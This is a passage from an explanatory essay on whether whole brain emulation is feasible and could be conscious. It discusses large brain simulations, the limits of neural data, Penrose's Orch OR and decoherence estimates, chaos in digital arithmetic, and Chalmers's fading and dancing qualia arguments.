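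The synapses also never change, and one of CerebroSim's techniques for saving memory depends on this. The program can store the recipe for a sequence of random numbers, rather than the synapses themselves, and regenerate each synapse whenever a signal reaches it. This works because the synapses hold no information beyond the recipe. A person's synapses reflect what that person has learned, so an emulation would have to store them individually and keep updating them.

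As evidence that their model is realistic, Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons from a region that handles touch, in a normal state and an epileptic one. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the model's output and real brain scans. Nobody could ask this model a question, because it has no senses, memories or body.

Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, whom Tangermann quotes, says that even if researchers can make "simulations of the size of a brain", they can't make simulations of the brain. A random network with 86 billion neurons is about as close to a person as a random string of three billion DNA letters is to a human genome. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't, which is a good reason to build them. But these simulations mainly show, for the inference from fly to human, that the number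 of neurons is no longer a barrier if each neuron is simple.

### The data nobody has

The distinction between size and likeness is also central to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent review of the field. The report calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

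Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, grades brain models on separate criteria, since a model can do well on one and badly on another. For scale, CerebroSim is one grade short of a faithful emulation because it covers the whole brain but has no virtual body. It gets the same grade for its point-like spiking neurons. For adaptation, it gets the lowest grade because its connections are fixed, the same grade as a system with no biological basis.

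Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware bottlenecks in emulating a brain of mammalian size are now memory and the connections between processors, rather than processing speed. They consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental limit.

Recording neural activity is furthest behind. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. According to Schons, the best recordings that pick out single cells cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, half in a worm, 2% in a mouse and practically none in a human. Today's optical methods can track a million cells about 20 times a second, which is about 20 million measurements. According to Asimov Press, recording a human brain would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, nearly a million times more.

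Wiring maps have improved faster. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on small animals. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press calculates that bringing this down to a billion dollars would require a price of about one cent per neuron. As with the fly, a wiring map alone wouldn't be enough for an emulation, because nobody can yet reliably infer how a neuron behaves from its structure.

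That last problem may be the most important, because scientists will probably never be able to record every neuron in a living human brain. The Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, accepts that scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules. It expects a human emulation in a few decades. Asimov Press suggests the late 2040s, but adds that this could be 20 to 50 years too early.

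A wider group of neuroscientists is more cautious. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?*. About 70% thought that the pattern and strength of connections are the main physical basis of long-term memory. The median respondent gave around a 40% chance that an emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain, and expected the first human emulation in about 2125. Their doubts are about whether a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation, which doesn't imply that neurons do anything uncomputable.

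Asimov Press expects researchers to build the first human emulation by combining data from many people, which would produce a generic brain without any particular person's memories. This would make little difference to the main argument, because a generic emulation that talked and acted like a conscious person would raise the same question of whether it had experiences.

### How far down does an emulation have to go?

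All these estimates depend on how much detail an emulation needs. In their 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail. The coarsest treats the mind as a set of high-level modules. Finer levels represent networks of spiking neurons, then the electrical behaviour of membranes and channels, then the cell's chemistry and proteins, then single molecules, and finally quantum interactions. Most of the experts they consulted guessed that an emulation would need something between spiking networks and cell chemistry.

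The computing power needed depends enormously on the level of detail simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second for a spiking network, 10²² with detailed electrical behaviour, and 10⁴³ with individual molecules. CerebroSim sustained about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, around a fortieth of the lowest estimate.

In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean argues that there may be no convenient level of detail at which to stop. His objection relies on what he calls causal closure. A simplified description of the brain is causally closed if its present state and outside inputs, such as sights and sounds, are enough to predict its next state without the details it leaves out.

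This can be stated more exactly. Let s be the complete physical state of a brain, s′ its state a moment later, and A(s) the simplified description of s. The description is closed if there is a rule P such that, for every possible s and any given input:

P(A(s)) = A(s′)

A simplified description of the brain is closed only if any two brains that share it now will still share it a moment later. If two brains could have identical spikes and then diverge because their chemistry differs, a description that includes only spikes is not closed, and a program that tracks only spikes will sometimes be wrong about what the brain does next.

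McLean thinks this happens constantly. His main example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals between astrocytes, which are brain cells that influence neurons. It breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and makes people sleepy. Inside a neuron, ATP is a source of another molecule that can change the cell's response in less than a second. A model that includes ATP must also include whatever affects ATP, such as temperature and ion channels, so there is more and more to model.

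He also gives a reason to expect this. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines. A brain only has to run one mind, so separating the two would have given it no evolutionary advantage. Separation also takes energy, and natural selection tends to build new functions from existing structures. If McLean is right, the brain has no separate program to copy.

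Perfect closure is too strict a requirement, however. One commenter pointed out that even a laptop doesn't have it, since a faulty wire can change what it does. McLean agrees that closure comes in degrees. He argues only against the claim that a practical computer could produce the same experience as a particular brain, and he leaves open whether a less exact emulation could be conscious.

Another reader replied that an emulation needn't reproduce a person's exact train of thought. A program that estimates a number by random sampling might give 7.98 with one set of random numbers and 8.01 with another, when the true answer is 8. If the random numbers came from a wind gauge, reproducing one exact run would require simulating the atmosphere, but the program could get an equally good answer without that simulation. Similarly, a stray interaction between two groups of neurons might once in five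 years make someone think of the Red Army just after thinking of bananas. An emulation that left out that interaction would miss the thought but still be a good emulation of the person.

McLean answered that he isn't worried about random noise. The sampling program doesn't much depend on which random numbers it gets, but it depends heavily on the functions it calls at every step, and a description that left one out would be useless. So the disagreement is about whether the brain's chemistry is more like the random numbers or the functions. The reader thinks that if a chemical process does something systematic and useful, scientists can work out what it does and write code that does the same.

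Adenosine is a good test of this because its effects are certainly systematic. An emulation that never got sleepy would soon stop behaving like a person. But adenosine builds up over hours, and a model might capture most of its influence with a few slowly changing numbers for each region of the brain, without tracking any molecules. People also remain recognisably themselves through fevers, coffee and sleepless nights, all of which change the brain's chemistry. That would be surprising if a person's character depended on every chemical detail. Still, McLean mentions many other processes, and just a few that can't be summarised so simply would make an emulation intractable, though not uncomputable.

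### Testing whether an emulation is good enough

If an emulation only has to behave as the person might have, someone has to decide what counts as close enough. Linssen and Koene propose two sets of tests. One compares the simulated network's activity with a real brain's, measuring how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, and how closely the firing of different neurons is synchronized. These measures can reveal errors in the simulation method as well as in the model of the biology. For instance, time steps that are too long make simulated neurons fire together when real ones wouldn't.

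The other set compares the emulation with the person. It includes standard tests of memory, language, planning and attention, along with questions about private memories. The emulation's results should match the person's, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Some technical mistakes would show up clearly. For example, if the software that traced the wiring had missed synapses, the emulation might have amnesia.

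Linssen and Koene don't say what score should count as a pass. One reasonable standard would be how much the person's own scores vary, for example after a bad night's sleep. An emulation would pass if its scores differed from the original's by no more than that. But the tests would have to cover long periods, since an emulation with faulty learning might seem perfect on its first day and become less and less like the person over the following year.

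Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for fidelity. The tests are even less suited to detecting experience. Some come from consciousness research, such as checking whether the subject understands a scene from a film. A faithful emulation would pass these because the person would have passed, and defenders of the unconscious-emulation option already expect it to pass.

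The tests could, however, help settle the dispute over detail. Researchers could run one version of an emulation with ATP and another without it, and compare both with the original. If both matched it equally well over months of simulated life, researchers could leave ATP out. A fly or a larval zebrafish is the obvious place to start. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend much the same strategy of collecting as much detail as possible about small brains, then finding out by experiment which details a faithful emulation needs.

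## A neuron no computer can reproduce

Simulating a neuron in more detail takes more computing power, but the uncomputable-neuron option is true only if human neurons make use of something that no amount of computing power could reproduce. Some mathematical problems can't be solved by any computer, however powerful. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued for decades that human neurons do make use of something uncomputable.

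### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could derive theorems. Let F be a formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would also prove a contradiction. So F doesn't prove G, which means G is true.

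Penrose applies this to people roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a computer could reproduce a mathematician's reasoning. Some formal system F would then prove exactly the statements that the mathematician could come to accept by sound reasoning.
2. Sound reasoning never leads to a contradiction, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove its own statement G, which is true.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and so can see that G is true.
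5. The mathematician therefore accepts a statement that F doesn't prove, which contradicts the first step.
6. So no computer could reproduce the mathematician's reasoning.

The usual objection is to the fourth step. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F, a complete description of their own reasoning, is consistent. Someone would have to extract a real person's F from the workings of a whole brain, and nobody could tell by reading it that it was consistent.

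Aaronson doubts that people have this kind of insight even into much simpler systems. He is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him too. But if someone adds a very strong axiom about infinite sets, he has no idea whether the result is consistent. He judges such systems by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a computer program from doing the same. Turing gave much the same reply in 1950, arguing that a machine needn't be infallible to be as clever as a person.

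People also have blind spots like F's. Penrose can't truthfully assert the sentence "Penrose will never assert this sentence", though anyone else might. It doesn't follow that other people's brains can do something his can't.

An emulation makes the problem with the argument easier to see. The computer may do its arithmetic on voltages without error while the emulated mathematician guesses, makes mistakes and changes her mind. If the original mathematician would say that G is true, so would the emulation. This isn't a contradiction, because the emulated mathematician's statements don't have to form a consistent system.

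When Penrose and Aaronson discussed the argument in 2016, Penrose replied that it was about people's ability to move from a system S to a stronger one that they had implicitly accepted by relying on S, and not about mystically seeing that a system is consistent. This version is better, since anyone who trusts the proofs in S ought to accept that S is consistent. But a program can also add the statement "S is consistent" to S, and then do the same to the result. Gödel's theorem limits any fixed procedure for repeating this step, so Penrose's argument requires that people can go beyond every such procedure without error. Aaronson's uncertainty about strong axioms suggests that they can't.

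Penrose has also argued that even if individuals make mistakes, mathematicians as a community converge on the truth. Aaronson answered that they do so only haphazardly, with no guarantees, and that a community of robots might do the same. At the same meeting, Penrose argued that a special procedure for producing theorems would not have saved our ancestors from sabre-toothed tigers, so natural selection must have given us a general capacity to understand. That seems likely, but he still has to show that general understanding can't be computed, which was the point in dispute.

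### Quantum collapse inside neurons

Even if Penrose is right about mathematicians, he would still need a physical process to explain their ability. Aaronson argues that a big enough computer could simulate the known laws governing the brain's atoms, and he credits Penrose with recognising that the only real way to avoid this conclusion is to propose new laws.

Penrose looks for uncomputable processes in quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places at once. When someone measures it, only one outcome appears, and the standard theory gives only the probability of each possible outcome. Penrose thinks that gravity makes superpositions collapse by themselves, and that the outcome depends on something uncomputable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff built this into a theory called Orch OR (orchestrated objective reduction), in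 which these collapses occur inside neurons and produce moments of experience.

The theory places the collapses in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells to keep their shape. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between shapes. Many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together, which lasts for a time

t = ħ / E

where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics and E is a measure of the gravitational difference between the superposed arrangements. More tubulins mean a larger E and an earlier collapse. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, the original version had about 20 billion tubulins collapsing together every 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second.

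The main physical objection is that a warm, wet brain would destroy the superposition long before then. Each stray molecule that bumps into something in a superposition carries away information about which state the thing is in, and the superposition soon has no observable effects. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly it would happen.

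He first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, which would put about a million sodium ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. A collision would end a single ion's superposition after about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first such collision would come about a million times sooner, after 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neural events take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds.

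For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink of electric charge that travels along the tube and is in two places at once. He estimated the decoherence time as

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here, a is the distance to the nearest ion outside, m is that ion's mass, and kT is the typical energy of heat motion. N is the number of charges in the kink, q the size of each charge, g the constant for electric forces, and s the distance between the two superposed positions. With N about 1,000 and s at least the width of the tube, τ is about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

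Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, reply that this isn't their theory. They agree that a neuron can't stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. But in Orch OR the atomic nuclei in each tubulin are displaced by only about the width of a nucleus, which makes s about ten million times smaller. Since the formula divides by s, this alone would raise τ to roughly 10⁻⁶ seconds, and their other corrections raise it to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. If the protein actin forms a gel around the microtubules and keeps the nearby water orderly, they think τ could reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. They also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, when they should last for less time.

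Other physicists' estimates fall in between. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, and *Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules* (2010) gives no more than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ seconds.

| Estimate | What is in superposition | Seconds before decoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | a neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | a kink of charge in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
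| *Quantum Models of Mind* | tubulin in a microtubule | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules* | electric dipoles in a microtubule | at most 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | tubulin shapes | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Estimates of how long a superposition could last in a microtubule differ by a factor of up to a trillion, and all of them are calculated rather than measured. Tegmark's figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds doesn't refute Orch OR, because he calculated it for a different superposition from the one the theory proposes. But the only estimate long enough for the 25 milliseconds that Orch OR originally required depends on favourable assumptions about the gel and water around microtubules.

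Since 2014 the theory's defenders have required superpositions to last for much less time. Ma and Wang report that, in the newer version, collapses may occur every 10⁻⁷ seconds, with slower beats between vibrations accounting for the brain's familiar rhythms. However, a quicker collapse needs a larger E. About 10¹⁵ tubulins would have to be in superposition together, some 50,000 times as many as before and about one in every 10,000 in the brain. Keeping that many undisturbed seems harder, even for a shorter time.

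### Recent experiments on microtubules

Several recent experiments suggest that microtubules have some role in anaesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. They exposed the rats to an anaesthetic gas and timed how long each rat could still turn over when laid on its back. On average, the rats kept this ability 69 seconds longer than they had before receiving the drug. The researchers doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

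Every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have developed a tolerance to the gas. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But in four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions. And when the researchers excluded eight outliers, the drug's estimated effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which is no larger than the effect they thought tolerance could have. The study is suggestive, but it's too small to rule out tolerance. Ma and Wang say that a study of mice with different drugs broadly replicated the effect, and they call for larger studies by independent laboratories.

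Other researchers have looked for quantum effects directly. Ma and Wang describe a study in which energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules, further than ordinary hopping between molecules easily explains. Anaesthetics shortened the distance in that study. Most of this work uses microtubules outside a living brain. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics also weaken the collective emission of light by groups of molecules in microtubules, and whether higher doses weaken it more.

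Wiest (2025), who also worked on the rat study, takes a much more favourable view in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. The paper cites evidence of a large entangled quantum state in the living human brain that varies with consciousness and working memory. Even if this evidence holds up, it wouldn't show that neurons are uncomputable. Quantum computers use entangled states too, and an ordinary computer can calculate anything they can, though it may take far longer. Penrose's argument requires collapses whose outcomes follow an uncomputable rule, and none of these experiments tested for such a rule.

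### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Without Penrose's new physics, quantum mechanics is computable, but simulating it can take enormous computing power. Describing n particles that each have two possible states generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If neurons relied on large superpositions, simulating a brain might be impractical on an ordinary computer but possible on a quantum computer.

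Quantum events are also random, so no program can predict individual outcomes. But a computer with a source of random numbers can generate them with the right probabilities. An emulation doesn't need more than this, since the person's own neurons wouldn't produce the same random events twice either.

Copying is a separate difficulty. The no-cloning theorem proves that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine copies the state 0 to give 00 and the state 1 to give 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine's effect on a superposition is the sum of its effects on the parts. Leaving out the constants, it does this:

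0 + 1 → 00 + 11

But two separate copies of the original would be:

(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11

So the machine has failed to copy the superposition.

Aaronson asks whether something about a person's identity might depend on quantum states that can't be copied. If so, nobody could scan you and make a second you. Quantum teleportation could send your state to Mars, but only by destroying the original. A computer could still calculate what neurons do from some other starting state, just as it could calculate how a cup of tea behaves without a clone of the tea's exact quantum state. The no-cloning theorem might therefore prevent the emulation of a particular person while allowing an emulation of somebody much like them.

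The theorem may not prevent even that. Tegmark's figures for firing neurons imply that the pattern of which neurons fire is ordinary, classical information, and the theorem doesn't limit copying such information.

Knight (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from copying in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, arguing that nobody can copy or repeat a conscious state because two separate copies would have to share one continuing identity. Since anyone can copy a program, Knight concludes that no digital computer could host a person's mind. Aaronson more tentatively explores the idea that a conscious being must constantly amplify microscopic events whose causes nobody has ever recorded. On that view, a person passing slips of paper around couldn't create consciousness, however good the calculation. Both ideas allow a computer to reproduce the behaviour of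 neurons but rule out consciousness in the result, so they support the unconscious-emulation option.

### Chaos and the digits a computer leaves out

Brains also seem to work with quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages, while a digital computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. The missing digits hardly matter in most calculations, but in a chaotic system these tiny differences grow until they substantially change the result.

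The doubling map is a simple example. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more, which is written x → 2x modulo 1. Starting from 0.1, the exact sequence is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, and these four values then repeat for ever.

A computer usually stores such numbers with 53 significant binary digits. In binary, 0.1 goes on for ever (0.000110011…), so the computer rounds it to a number whose last non-zero digit is in the 55th place after the point. Each doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes any 1 that crosses the point, so after 55 steps the stored number is exactly 0.

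| Step | Exact value | Computer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 (rounded) |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 (very nearly) |
| 48 | 0.6 | 0.6015625 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.40625 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 53 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 54 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.6 | 0 |

From then on the computer's value is always 0. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied this map and versions with other multipliers. They found that computers sometimes get the averages of a chaotic system wrong. Scientists usually trust those averages, though they have long known that a computer can't follow one path through such a system for long. With every even multiplier, the computer's value also ends up stuck at 0. Odd multipliers give nearly correct averages. Fractions are more worrying because the results look plausible, yet some averages are wrong by up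 to 7.5% when the multiplier is 3/2 and by up to 14% when it is 4/3.

This happens because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so every path eventually repeats. For the multiplier 3/2, the researchers found only ten repeating loops in standard 32-bit arithmetic, the longest with 11,050 steps. They argue that extra digits wouldn't fix the problem. Tufts Now (2019) reports Boghosian's view that even a quantum computer wouldn't fix it if it stored numbers the same way. The Science Museum's *The problem with digital computers* quotes Coveney's broader claim that "Computers can't simulate everything".

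The science writer Roger Highfield, who has written with Coveney, applies the result to minds in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (2026). He notes that brains are full of feedback and chaos, and that an MIT group has proposed that thought depends on analogue computation by brain waves interfering with one another. He therefore questions whether a digital machine can do everything an analogue one can.

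The doubling map is computable despite this collapse. A programmer who wants 20 correct binary digits after 1,000 steps can start with 1,020. A program that stores 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 never makes an error. The number of digits needed grows with the length of the run, but it is finite for any finite run, including one as long as a human life.

A brain is also noisy, unlike the doubling map. Suppose random noise changes x by about a millionth at every step. Each change doubles with every later step, so after 20 steps it is about as large as x. The starting number's binary digits beyond the first 20 or so have almost no influence, because the noise is larger than they are. If a programmer adds random millionths to the computer's version, it no longer collapses, and its values spread evenly between 0 and 1 as they should.

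The same applies to neurons, whose channels open and close at random and whose molecules constantly jostle. Their voltages aren't even continuous, because charge crosses the membrane in whole ions. In a typical neuron, one ion changes the voltage by roughly a millionth of a millivolt. A computer using 53 binary digits can represent steps about a hundred million times smaller, but a neuron can't use digits that its own noise erases. Hagan and colleagues, who want the brain to be uncomputable, also reject an analogue account of synapses, because neurons release their chemical messengers in separate packets.

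For the same reason, an emulation only has to follow a course typical of the person. If the person's morning could be rerun from breakfast, small random events would soon make it go differently too.

Boghosian and colleagues would reply that their simulations got typical behaviour wrong. Their warning matters for emulations because a small bias in a learning rule could do real damage over simulated years. But their map has no noise and nothing that reduces errors, whereas the leak in a neuron constantly pulls its voltage back towards rest. They also found smaller errors where the repeating loops were longer, so more digits might help with the fractional multipliers after all. Programmers can check for such bias by rerunning a simulation with more digits and comparing it with recordings from living cells.

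### What the defender has to say about flies

Like human neurons, fly neurons contain microtubules, ions and noise. If a computer can reproduce everything relevant that fly neurons do, anyone who thinks human neurons are uncomputable has to explain what human neurons do that fly neurons don't.

Orch OR doesn't provide an obvious answer. Its original version needed only the tubulin in a few thousand neurons, and a fly's brain has far more neurons than that. A fly's neurons are much smaller than human ones, but the formula predicts that having fewer tubulins would only slow the collapse. Penrose's mathematical argument does separate people from flies, because flies can't reason about whether a mathematical system is consistent. But it gives no reason why the difference should lie inside single neurons.

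The defender can instead deny that anyone has reproduced a fly's neurons. This is a fair reply for now, because the best model covers two reflexes and can't learn. But if the defender is right, models should keep failing at something real flies do, even as researchers add learning, hunger and the missing chemistry, and however much data and computing power they use. The failures so far don't look permanent. The model's mistake about the Usnea neurons, for instance, probably came from missing chemistry.

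### Would an uncomputable neuron be conscious?

Even a proof that human neurons are uncomputable wouldn't explain why people have experiences. Aaronson imagines a device that solves Turing's problem of determining whether any given program will stop. No computer can do this, yet the device seems "just as 'robotic'" as any computer, and adding one to the brain would amount to a hardware upgrade.

Ma and Wang make a related criticism of Orch OR. They ask which collapses would correspond to the redness of red, and why any collapse should feel like anything. The theory's defenders answer that the ingredients of experience are built into space and time, and that collapse gives the brain access to them. If so, those ingredients explain experience, and it isn't clear why the collapse also has to be uncomputable.

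The option also wouldn't show that only brains can be conscious. If neurons use an uncomputable process, engineers might learn to use it too. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that quantum theories of consciousness rule out consciousness in ordinary computers but not, in principle, in machines that run on quantum hardware. Orch OR would presumably require hardware in which the right kind of collapse really happens.

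Such a machine might reproduce everything a person's neurons do, including whatever no computer can calculate, without containing any living cells. People could then ask whether it had experiences or only behaved as if it did, just as they ask about an emulation on an ordinary computer.

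## A brain replaced neuron by neuron

If human neurons are computable, an emulation could in principle behave just as a person does. The remaining question is whether it could do so without experiencing anything. In the best-known argument that it couldn't, we imagine turning a brain into a machine a little at a time and ask when experience could disappear.

### Moravec's operation

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the idea famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a patient who lies awake in an operating theatre beside a powerful computer. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of tiny instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models what this layer does. The computer runs the program on the same inputs as the real tissue, and the surgeon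 adjusts the program until its signals are almost identical to the tissue's.

The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the real layer and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button a few times and, according to Moravec, "should experience no difference". Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts the hand out, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes up in a new body.

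Moravec says the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, but he doesn't explain why. Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) offers two arguments that could supply a reason.

### Fading qualia

Qualia are the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. Chalmers claims that a system's functional organisation determines its qualia. To describe this organisation, one lists the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and a rule for how each part changes. If x₁ to xₙ are the present states of the parts and u is the input from outside, the next state of part i is:

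xᵢ′ = fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ, u)

The description has to be detailed enough to settle how the system would behave in any situation, but it leaves out what the parts are made of. Chalmers's first argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine called Robot has the same functional organisation as you, with silicon chips instead of neurons, and experiences nothing.
2. Imagine a series of brains between yours and Robot's. Each has one more chip than the last, and each chip does the job of the neuron it replaces.
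3. You are conscious and Robot isn't, so somewhere in the series experience either vanishes all at once or gradually fades.
4. If it vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron wipes out a whole field of vivid experience. No known basic law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences and sincerely describes them as vivid.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so experience probably stays, and Robot is conscious after all.

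Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise, which to him is a distant rumble. He is sincere and reasons as well as you do, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers grants that this involves no contradiction and argues only that the world is unlikely to work that way.

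*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out a simpler version of the argument, in which each replacement is too small to affect consciousness, so all of them together can't affect it either. The same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains you remove. Chalmers avoids this mistake because he allows that small changes could add up to a total loss, and objects instead to what Joe would have to be like.

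Some philosophers have tried to make the sudden loss less strange. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an equation that Sebastián and Martínez proposed in 2024:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is how vivid a person's experience is, and L rises and falls with the number of active neurons. In a conscious brain, H settles where H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L)) / 2. As L falls from 0 to −0.25, H falls only from 1 to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the square root has no real value, and H drops to 0. Losing one more neuron could therefore end experience without any jump in the underlying law. But as Mogensen points out, Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness follows such an equation, and H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it drops, which would put the person in Joe's position during that time.

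### Dancing qualia

If the first argument works, Robot has some experience, but Robot might still see blue where you see red. Chalmers's second argument is meant to rule this out too:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of you has a blue experience when you have a red one.
2. Imagine replacing your brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeably small changes couldn't turn red into blue, so at least one step makes a difference large enough to notice.
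3. Go back to just before that step. Install the silicon circuit next to the tenth of the brain that it would replace, with a switch that connects one or the other to everything else.
4. Flip the switch, and the apple on your desk changes from red to blue. Flip it back, and the apple is red again.
5. Both circuits send the same signals to the rest of your brain, so you carry on as if nothing had happened. You don't even think that the colour has changed.
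6. Someone who was paying attention would surely notice such a change, so the experience probably doesn't change at all.

If silicon merely weakened experience, the same switch would make it alternate between vivid and faint. Chalmers replaces only a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. His argument can't rule out very slight differences, such as between two neighbouring shades of dark red, but he sees no reason why nature would allow only those.

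Moravec's button is almost exactly this switch. In 1995 Chalmers thought the argument from switching was stronger than the argument from fading, because the change would happen before the person's eyes. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now prefers the argument from fading.

### What each replacement has to match

A functionally equivalent chip must do more than keep the person talking normally. The first chip sits among living cells, so it must detect their electrical and chemical signals, calculate how the neuron would have responded, and send the right ones back on time. It must also change with experience, as the neuron would have.

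Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the chips can exchange digital signals, and engineers can remove the chemistry between them. Each chip's state must still depend on the other's in the way the neurons' states did, but only chips at the edges of the silicon region have to handle real chemicals. When no neurons are left, the only remaining edges are where the brain meets the body.

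The two circuits must also be in matching states when someone flips the switch. Chalmers suggests feeding both the same inputs all along. Noise would still make their states differ slightly, but the person would notice nothing unusual if the difference were no larger than the noise in an ordinary brain.

### Reports that couldn't have been different

Joe's chips guarantee that he will describe his experience as vivid, so his description is no evidence that it is vivid. Chalmers accepts this and relies instead on a general claim that rational people who are paying attention can judge their own experiences fairly accurately. If Joe's experience had faded, he would be an extreme exception to this claim.

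The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises, as chips replace his neurons, that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies convincingly that the patient's horror would be a new thought, yet nothing in his head is doing anything new. His remaining neurons fire as they would have done without the chips, and Searle is unlikely to want to attribute the horror to the chips themselves.

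So if Joe's experience fades, he doesn't notice. Chalmers finds this hard to believe of someone with "no functional pathology". Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's reply that Joe's ability to introspect has failed completely, which sounds like a pathology. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation is normal assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar point about the switch. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signal before and after the flip, it isn't absurd that introspection would miss a real change.

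The evidence for Chalmers's general claim also comes entirely from people whose brains are made of neurons. If experience depends on living tissue, these people's judgements about their experience might be accurate because the same tissue produces both. Replacing the tissue while preserving its signals could then change the experience without changing the judgements. Someone who thinks the emulation would be unconscious can therefore trust ordinary people's introspection and distrust Joe's.

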